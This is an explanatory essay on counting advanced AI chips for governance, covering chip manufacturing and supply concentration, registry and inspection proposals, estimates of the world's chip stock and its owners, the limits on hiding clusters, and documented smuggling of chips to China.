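# Counting advanced AI chips as a basis for governance, and the problem of secret production

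## What are advanced AI chips, and who makes them?

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running large AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell series, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Developers of the most capable AI systems need thousands of these chips, and very few factories can make them. Some proposals for governing AI therefore rely on chip accounting, in which governments would record how many AI chips exist, where they are and who holds them, and use the record to check that nobody is training AI systems in breach of a rule. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes an international chip registry among its policy options.

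Such a record covers only reported chips. If a state or a firm can make AI chips in secret, the record may be internally consistent and its total still be too low. How serious this problem is depends a good deal on how firms make the chips and how few firms can make them.

### Why training takes thousands of chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. A computer multiplies an input by these weights and adds up the results to produce an output. To train the network, a developer runs examples from a vast collection of text, images or code through it, repeatedly measuring how far off the output is and adjusting the weights slightly. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of the multiplications do not depend on each other's results, so a processor that does many at once finishes far sooner than one that does them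 one at a time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen, are good at this. Sastry and colleagues trace the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training.

Compute means computing power, and its two measures are easy to confuse. People measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers with decimals. They measure the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100 has a theoretical maximum speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that many developers now use for training. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,600 years. Twenty thousand H100s sustaining half their maximum speed would finish in about two months.

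The chips in such a run have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together in large data centres with fast internal networks and a large power supply. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute comes from using more chips, roughly 33% from longer training runs and the remaining 27% from better chips. But Sastry and colleagues point out that some specialised models do impressive things with far less compute.

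### A common unit for different chips

A count of chips means little if one chip does several times the work of another. The research organisation Epoch AI, which publishes the most detailed public estimates of the chip supply, therefore converts everything into H100-equivalents (H100e). The method, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes it, is to take the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform, divide it by the H100's figure, and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so:

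1,000,000 TPUv7 × 2.3 = 2,300,000 H100e

Older chips count as less than one H100 each. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 147,645 of its earlier A100 chips in the first quarter of 2022 and converts that figure to 46,554 H100e, a little under a third of an H100 per chip.

The H100e measures only a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed, a limitation that matters more than it used to. A chip that serves an AI model to users often spends its time waiting for data, so its performance also depends on its memory and its connections to other chips. Epoch has built a second index that includes these, and the Russian technology site iXBT reports the result in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the combined peak 8-bit speed of all AI chips ever sold grew 2.6 times, while their capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times. The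 second figure is a rough modelled estimate. When Epoch checked the method with a real AI system on Nvidia's GB300, the chip delivered about half the predicted throughput. A count in H100e may well still understate what the newest chips can do, but the unit is easier to use because chip designers publish the speeds that go into it.

### From design to data centre

**Design.** Nvidia is "fabless", meaning that it designs its chips and pays other firms to manufacture them. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped chips worth 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000 H100e, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. Nvidia's share may have changed since then, because Google has grown quickly. Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped about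 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e and twice the previous quarter's total, according to an estimate in You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

**Wafer processing.** The design goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, which are about 30 centimetres across. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface, add films that can be as thin as a single layer of atoms, and fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer.

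Fabs differ in how small they can make the circuits. Each generation of the manufacturing process is called a "node" and has a name such as 7nm or 3nm. The number no longer matches any one dimension on the chip, but a lower number means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, links Nvidia's Blackwell chips to TSMC's N4 process, a version of the 5nm generation.

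TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, dominates this step. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned 72.5% of the revenue of foundries (firms that make chips to other firms' designs), compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects TSMC to hold 44% in 2026 of a wider market that includes firms manufacturing their own designs. Both figures understate TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing because they also cover chips for phones, cars and televisions. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* attributes almost all AI chip manufacturing to TSMC.

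TSMC in turn depends on its toolmakers. Lithography machines can print finer lines with shorter wavelengths of light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes EUV machines. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to the US Congress by a former White House official, explains that a laser in these machines strikes droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that gives off the light, which a series of near-perfect mirrors guides to the wafer. One machine has over 100,000 parts, costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes three Boeing 747s to ship.

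DUV machines still print most layers of every modern chip. A fab without EUV can reach the 7nm node by printing a fine layer in several DUV passes, each slightly offset from the last, but every extra pass takes time and adds another chance of a defect. Chipmaking also requires specialised equipment other than lithography machines. According to McGuire, five firms (ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research of the United States) hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment.

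**Testing.** Probes test each chip on the finished wafer before a saw cuts it up. The share of chips that work is the yield. Large chips suffer most, because a bigger area is more likely to catch a defect somewhere. A textbook approximation, for defects that fall at random, is

yield ≈ e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A the area of the chip. With D at 0.1, a chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of about 90%, while an AI processor of 8 square centimetres has about 45%. A wafer with room for 60 such processors would then give 27 good ones. Designers soften the loss by including spare circuits and by selling partly defective chips with the bad sections switched off. Even so, anyone who wants to work out a fab's output from the wafers it consumes has to know the yield.

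**Packaging.** An AI processor needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with a stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, and a very wide connection to the processor. A packaging plant mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a base with dense wiring. Blackwell chips use TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, for which Zeng reports a capacity target of 125,000 wafers a month.

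Three firms supply the HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (the sum exceeds 100 because of rounding). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. A Counterpoint analyst expects Samsung to take the lead in 2027, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). The ranking among the three changes considerably, but no fourth firm has a listed share in Counterpoint's five quarters of data.

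**Servers and data centres.** Assemblers mount the packaged chips on boards, add ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling, and build them into servers and racks. Most of this equipment goes to a few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### The Chinese supply chain

China is building its own chip supply chain, partly because the United States and its allies restrict what they sell to it. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, SMIC runs China's most advanced known fabs, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM. All three are much smaller than the leading companies. Huawei accounted for 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the five designers' total, though outside estimates of Chinese output are uncertain. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit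 more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reports that SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC's revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026), and 79% of its wafer revenue came from 7nm and finer nodes. Much of SMIC's business is in simpler chips for consumer electronics.

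CXMT has risen fastest. According to Counterpoint, its share of the whole DRAM market grew from 4% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, then slipped to 9% in the third quarter (The Korea Times, *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3*, 2026). But DRAM in general is easier to make than HBM, and CXMT does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM ranking.

Equipment is the weakest part of China's chip supply chain. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and SMIC's 7nm production relies on foreign DUV machines. McGuire, who was arguing for tighter export controls, estimated in late 2025 that a fab with only Chinese tools could probably do no better than the 90nm node, which the industry first sold in 2004. Global Times, a state-run newspaper with an interest in promoting China's progress, says that domestic lithography machines are already in mass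 production and that one Chinese maker's machines have processed more than 10 million wafers. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the newspaper gives no node for those wafers, and a machine that prints coarse layers well is still far from able to print the finest layers of an AI chip.

### What a new fab costs, and how long it takes

A leading-edge fab costs on the order of $20 billion, according to the title of the engineering article from which McGuire takes his cost breakdown. In that breakdown, machines account for 70–80% of the capital expenditure, or $14–16 billion, most of it for equipment from the few toolmakers above. The remaining $4–6 billion covers the building and everything else.

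Building a fab takes years even when money is no obstacle. TSMC broke ground on its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. Once the building shell is up, engineers have to install and tune the machines, then raise the yield until production is profitable. Memory makers face the same delay. DRAM revenue is nearly five times that of a year before, but their major new fabs will not start production until 2028, according to a Counterpoint forecast reported by IT之家. Supply will grow, since TSMC has about 20 fabs under construction around the world, according to Toyo Keizai. But for the next two or three years, most AI chips will have to come from fabs that already exist or are already being built.

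### The stock of chips and the yearly flow

The *stock* is all the AI chips in existence at a given moment. The *flow* is the number of new ones that come out in a year. The two are connected by simple bookkeeping:

stock at year's end = stock at the start + new chips − retired chips

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its totals, reasoning that AI chips last several years and that older ones make up little of the total.

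The second reason is how fast the flow has grown. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so at the end of that year two-thirds of the world's AI compute was less than a year old. Growth has slowed slightly since. The stock rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which makes the new share 1.6 ÷ 2.6, or about 62%. The flow is rising at a similar rate. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute chip firms sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. While growth stays near this pace, a record that misses one recent year's production misses more compute than all the chips from earlier years combined.

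## Why does a known and limited supply help governance?

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute. A government could try to influence what they build by restricting any of these, or the skilled people who combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the most promising choice because it has four properties. Large amounts of it are *detectable*, because 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling and networking. It is *excludable*, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip running one job cannot run another. It is *quantifiable*, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also *concentrated* in a few firms.

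Data and algorithms are information, and anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A trained model is also just a file, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the model that results, as follows:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
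|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, but the contrast between a physical object and a file is hard to dispute. Chip accounting is therefore most useful for controlling who can train a large model, and does much less to control who runs a stolen copy.

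### What a limit adds, and what knowledge adds

A limited supply caps how many chips a violator could gather. If the world has a million AI chips, nobody can hide more than a million, and every chip in a hidden data centre is one that some other customer did not get.

Knowing the total allows an overseer to work out how many chips are missing:

unaccounted chips = chips ever made − chips that inspectors have found − chips confirmed destroyed

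Suppose that factories have made 1,000,000 chips, and that inspectors have found 940,000 and confirmed that another 20,000 were destroyed. That leaves 40,000 unaccounted for. Some of these may have gone to scrap without a record, and the inspectors may not know where the rest are or whether anyone is hiding them, but they do know that a violator can have hidden at most 40,000. If they did not know how many chips the factories had made, they could not tell whether 40,000 or 4 million were missing.

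Knowing how many chips exist helps little unless the supply is also limited, because if any workshop can make more, the figure is soon out of date. A limit also helps little if nobody knows the total, because the overseer cannot tell how close the declared chips come to it.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, apply this subtraction to an estimated supply of 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, because a million H100s would be fifty times the 20,000 that are enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. It also depends on a guess about how many more chips investigators could trace, and knowing which company owns a chip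 is weaker evidence than finding the chip in a building.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the effectiveness of checks on how chips are used depends on how much of the total stock is monitored. According to the paper, violators might keep small secret data centres but would still want to use monitored clusters, because most of the compute is there. Scarcity also helps because a violator who cannot find enough chips in secret has to do some of the work where inspectors can examine it.

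### Shavit's proposal: sampling from a complete list

Much of the later work on chip accounting draws on a design by a Harvard researcher, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). The design has three parts:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
- The chip's owner keeps a record of every training run, which inspectors can compare with the fingerprints.
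- Governments count chips at the fabs, follow the wafers through cutting and packaging, and enter each finished chip in a directory with its serial number and owner. If chips disappear on the way, the last recorded holder is responsible.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar registry, which would track each chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to the way governments already account for nuclear material.

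With a complete directory, inspectors do not need to visit every chip. Suppose that a forbidden training run used a share *q* of an owner's chips. One randomly chosen chip misses the run with probability 1 − *q*, so *s* independent choices all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ˢ. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors need

s ≈ ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − q)

If the run used 1% of the chips, about 230 inspections are needed, whether the owner has ten thousand chips or a million. Shavit's full formula also allows for repeated rounds of inspection and for chips that happened not to save a fingerprint during the run.

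A training run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock of chips, so inspectors have to check more chips to catch it. Shavit calculates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end would take about 770 inspections a year for an owner with 100,000 H100s, but about 77,000 for one with ten million. Limiting a known supply therefore reduces the number of inspections needed. Even for a large stock, the effort looks manageable. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100 (together about twice the world's compute in January 2026), he calculates 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

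But inspectors choose chips from the directory, so they can never select an unlisted one. If a state trains a model entirely on unlisted chips, inspectors could examine every listed chip and find nothing wrong. Shavit's design therefore requires that there be no secret stockpiles. It also needs security features that many of the chips sold by 2023 lacked, and a reliable way to tell a genuine training record from a forged one, which he left as an open problem.

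### The limit holds only for a time

Governments can treat the supply of chips as fixed for a year or two, because new fabs take years to build. Over longer periods, production grows and old chips break down or become outdated. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore separate tracking new chips from searching for existing ones. They expect tracking to stay feasible because few fabs, packaging plants and memory makers are involved, and because governments could halt production as a last resort. Finding existing chips is harder, but if every new chip is recorded, governments have to search only once, at the start of an agreement.

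Controlling new output also becomes more effective over time, because older chips make up a shrinking share of the total. Suppose governments recorded every chip made from today onwards but never found any older ones. If the world's AI compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, the unrecorded chips would make up 38% of it after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three, even if none failed.

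Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than on this share. A million hidden chips can train the same model whether the rest of the world has 20 million or 200 million. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans.

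The absolute number of working hidden chips may fall quite slowly. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year (an assumption for illustration), 81% would still work after two years. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of a threefold reduction each year, or ninefold over two years. The surviving chips would then be about seven times (0.81 × 9) as useful for reaching that level as the whole hidden stock was at the start.

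The measure that matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If governments fear that a violator will overtake the leading developers, old hidden chips become less important as the leaders add new ones, but the same chips become more important if the fear is that someone will reach a fixed, dangerous level of capability. An agreement that halts frontier progress also stops the leaders from pulling further ahead, so governments cannot count on old chips becoming irrelevant. Scher and colleagues want such an agreement, and therefore want governments to search for existing chips using sales records, power data, inspections and whistleblowers. Shavit had accepted a more limited goal. He expected older chips to matter less over time, but recognised that untracked ones would keep inspectors from reliably detecting training runs below a certain size.

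Governments could also keep the supply limited on purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining production quotas with a record of custody for each chip. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and six track production, but only two would cap it. A cap would save inspectors a lot of work, but new, recorded chips would take longer to outnumber the old ones.

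### Why track chips and not data centres?

AI chips run in large buildings that use a lot of power, so inspectors could look for those buildings without tracing the chips' earlier history. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this would be less reliable than tracing the chips.

Their main reason is that a state could divide a large cluster into many small ones. In distributed training, chips at different sites work on the same model and exchange results over long-distance links. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use twenty sites with 5,000 each. This would probably cost more than using one site, but a government that had decided to break an agreement could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres around the world already had a capacity above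 10 megawatts. The sites would also become easier to hide over time, because the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After two years, each site would need only about 2.3 megawatts for the same computing power.

Later evidence supports them, suggesting that satellite images can reveal large data centres but may miss small ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with the power of 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with the power of 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with the power of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They also report that an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may have better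 methods, but nobody in this test was trying to hide a data centre, which could make detection harder.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that most data centres have little to do with AI. They cite an estimate that other work accounted for more than 80% of data-centre power use, though AI's share has probably risen since 2024. Inspectors would still have to enter many irrelevant buildings, some of which run classified government networks. Once inside, they would look for AI chips anyway. The chips all come from fewer than 20 fabs, where inspectors could record them before they spread around the world.

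Scher and Thiergart still recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, though they think monitoring data centres alone may be enough for domestic regulation. Tracking chips from the fab works only if inspectors know about every fab, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that many of their methods require secret chip production to be infeasible. This is another reason to keep searching for data centres, since a search could find chips that are missing from production records.

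### Objections to governing through compute

**Better algorithms need fewer chips.** At the threefold yearly rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,100 in 2024. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, by itself cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, as much as it would normally fall in nearly two years.

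Sastry and colleagues reply that better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips. As long as extra compute keeps improving results, the most capable systems will still come from a few large chip owners, whom governments can regulate. This reply works for rules about the most advanced systems at any given time, but not for rules about a fixed level of danger, which more and more people will be able to reach.

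Regulators could respond by lowering the amount of compute at which their rules apply. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this regularly, using tests of how little compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. But each reduction brings smaller clusters under the rules, and smaller clusters are harder for inspectors to detect. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would also have to restrict some research on algorithms, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Without such restrictions, chip accounting helps only for a limited time, and nobody knows how long.

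**Consumer processors may substitute for AI chips.** A gaming GPU can do the same kind of arithmetic, and no proposal here would register every gaming computer. The main obstacle is slow communication between chips. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips, compared with 64 for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming GPU. Shavit cites research suggesting that large-scale training on consumer chips may be possible, though slower and much more expensive. He suggests that if it became practical, governments could regulate the high-capacity network switches that such a cluster might need. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice anyone who assembled consumer chips on a large scale.

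These replies are fairly convincing as long as a dangerous training run needs tens of thousands of processors. They would fail if better algorithms reduced the number to a few hundred. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

**A registry gives power to whoever runs it.** Sastry and colleagues warn that a central record of who owns which chips would attract spies, and that a leak could expose a company's plans to its competitors. Powerful firms might also persuade the regulator to apply the rules in their favour. The risks grow if the regulator can switch chips off remotely, because an attacker could take over the mechanism. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving out small-scale and non-AI computing, using technology that protects privacy, and setting legal and procedural limits on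 what the regulator may do.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligent AI, and perhaps one to ten people to control it. This will persuade only readers who already share their forecast. I think the registry alone has a better defence, because a list of chips and their owners reveals much less than monitoring what the chips compute, and it does not require a remote off switch. Shavit would also have an international consortium of governments run the supply-chain checks, so that no single state controlled the list. Even so, a government that knows where every chip in its territory is can seize them much more easily, and the consortium could do little to prevent that.

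## How complete is the count of chips today?

No public register lists the world's AI chips. The companies that design them know how many they have shipped, but most publish revenue rather than chip counts, so outsiders have to estimate the counts from revenue. The best public estimate is about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025. Researchers can name the owners of a little over three-quarters of this total, but they have identified the buildings that house only about 15% of it.

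### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data divides that revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and then divides each part by an average price:

number of chips ≈ computing revenue × share from that model ÷ average price

Revenue from the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) was about $126 billion up to October 2025. That means 4.2 million chips at $30,000 per chip, or 5 million at $25,000. Published prices for the H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include the server around the chip.

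Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided a rare check on outside estimates of its sales. He said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the second figure is equivalent to 3 million packages. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, which is 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, which is 15% too low. An inventory that does not define a chip could be wrong by a factor of two even if no chips are hidden.

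Google's TPUs have had no public price because Google has kept most of them for its own data centres. The estimate therefore starts from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and calculates a price per TPU from component costs plus Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon's chips are harder still to count. In March 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after replacing an inference from one large data-centre project with sales volumes that Amazon had disclosed, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

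The supply of components can also put an upper limit on the number of chips. If memory makers sold 80 million stacks of HBM for chips that carry eight each, no more than 10 million such chips could exist. The true number would be lower, since some stacks are still in warehouses and others end up in packages that fail.

### The latest total

In January 2026, Epoch AI published a total of more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), based on Nvidia revenue up to October 2025. Including the last months of 2025 brings the total to about 20 million. According to Epoch, most of the estimates for single chip models and quarters have a 90% range that spans a factor of about two.

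The count includes chips that have been sold but aren't yet running. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* guesses that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. The other 4 million would have been in lorries, warehouses, server factories and unfinished data centres. The total leaves out the $21 billion of inventory that Nvidia held, gaming GPUs, AI chips sold before 2022 and the output of several smaller Chinese designers.

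The 20 million figure is already out of date. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would have reached about 32 million H100e by mid-2026. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) still gave a world total of about 20 million AI chips, credited to Epoch. This is probably the figure for the end of 2025, with "H100-equivalents" shortened to "chips".

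### Finding the owners

Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts estimate how much each buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data compares those estimates with the customers' capital spending. It also allows for the 5–10% discount that the largest buyers seem to get, which raises their estimated chip counts by 3–6%.

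For CoreWeave, the largest cloud company specialising in AI chips, electricity is a better guide. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch adjusted this ratio for newer chips, applied it to the capacity CoreWeave reported in 2025, and estimated that the company was running 781,000 H100e at the end of the year. A second calculation, based on the computing power per megawatt of a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, gives 734,000, or 6% less. Outsiders can make a close estimate for a company that publishes this much.

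Many owners publish far less. About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips belongs to companies outside the main list, mostly dozens of smaller AI cloud companies and government-backed projects outside the United States. Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown. Identifying a chip's owner also does not establish where the chip is, because companies often keep chips outside their home country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not try to locate the chips, and notes that Epoch's separate database of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's stock.

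### Does a million untraced chips limit what someone could hide?

Koopmanschap and Barten used this ownership data for the subtraction described in the previous section. They call their 20.2 million "chips", but the figures only make sense in H100e. They attribute 1.12 million to China, but Chinese customers had legally bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s alone by April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with US export rules, so 1.5 million of them equal only about 224,000 H100e. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* also quotes a New York Times figure of 1.16 million H100e for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, which is close to Koopmanschap and Barten's 1.12 million.

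Anyone searching for hardware has to find physical chips, but H100e measures computing power. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a million H100e could be as few as 400,000 chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, supplied half of the world's peak computing power by mid-2026.

About 4.5 million of the 20.2 million H100e have no named corporate owner. Of these, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that building permits, sales records and whistleblowers could account for all but about a million, their upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

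The figure of a million untraced H100e is a judgement, because nobody has done the tracing yet. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a bookkeeping error of about the same size. In April 2026, Epoch found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%. The untraced number would also grow with the stock. If investigators could trace the same share of 32 million H100e, about 1.6 million would remain.

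A more basic weakness is that the subtraction treats a chip with a known owner as safe. A government planning to break an agreement could use chips owned by well-known companies in its own territory, and these would not be counted among the missing million.

The physical evidence sets a much tighter limit for a single site. One of the largest known AI data centres, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100e and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI. Nobody could plausibly hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten think even 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal in one place, although they cannot rule it out. The million-chip figure is more useful as a rough limit on what a violator could spread across many small sites.

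### Smuggling to China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smuggling is the best-documented form of diversion, and it shows how many recorded chips can go missing.

Grunewald and Fist (2025), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated the trade in restricted chips from sales within China. Selling these chips is legal there, so sellers advertise and journalists can find them. Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Their median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000.

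Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines this approach with a second one. Its resale estimate assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds the chips that buyers probably imported without a middleman, which brings the estimate to 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025.

Epoch's estimate of diverted chips starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100 equivalents were diverted or have gone missing. Epoch lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gives 530,000. A weighted blend of this estimate and another one gives 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock.

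| Median estimate, with 90% range | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Both years (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025. Epoch's resale model also follows the CNAS method. ChinaTalk counted the 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but Epoch's conversion gives about 103,000 because some of the chips were older A100s.

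The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators discover about 25% of it, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The 25% estimate draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because catching one smuggler often exposes earlier shipments. At that rate, each chip in a genuine case represents four smuggled chips, and at 10% it represents ten.

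### The main cases

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, the US Justice Department charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through a front company. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and most of the front company's orders allegedly went there. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion to about 141,000 H100e. News of this one case raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 by almost a third, from 240,000 to 312,000.

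The other large case, Megaspeed, comes from press reporting rather than an indictment. The Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at the company's sites. Like other chip accounting, this comparison shows that about 50,000 chips are missing but not where they went. Epoch says it is possible that none of them reached China.

The remaining cases are much smaller. In the Hao Global case, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100-class chips believed to have reached China. Other cases on Epoch AI's list involve about 10,000 chips (Aperia), 5,600 (Li Ming), 1,600 (ALX Solutions) and 400 (Janford Realtor). Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

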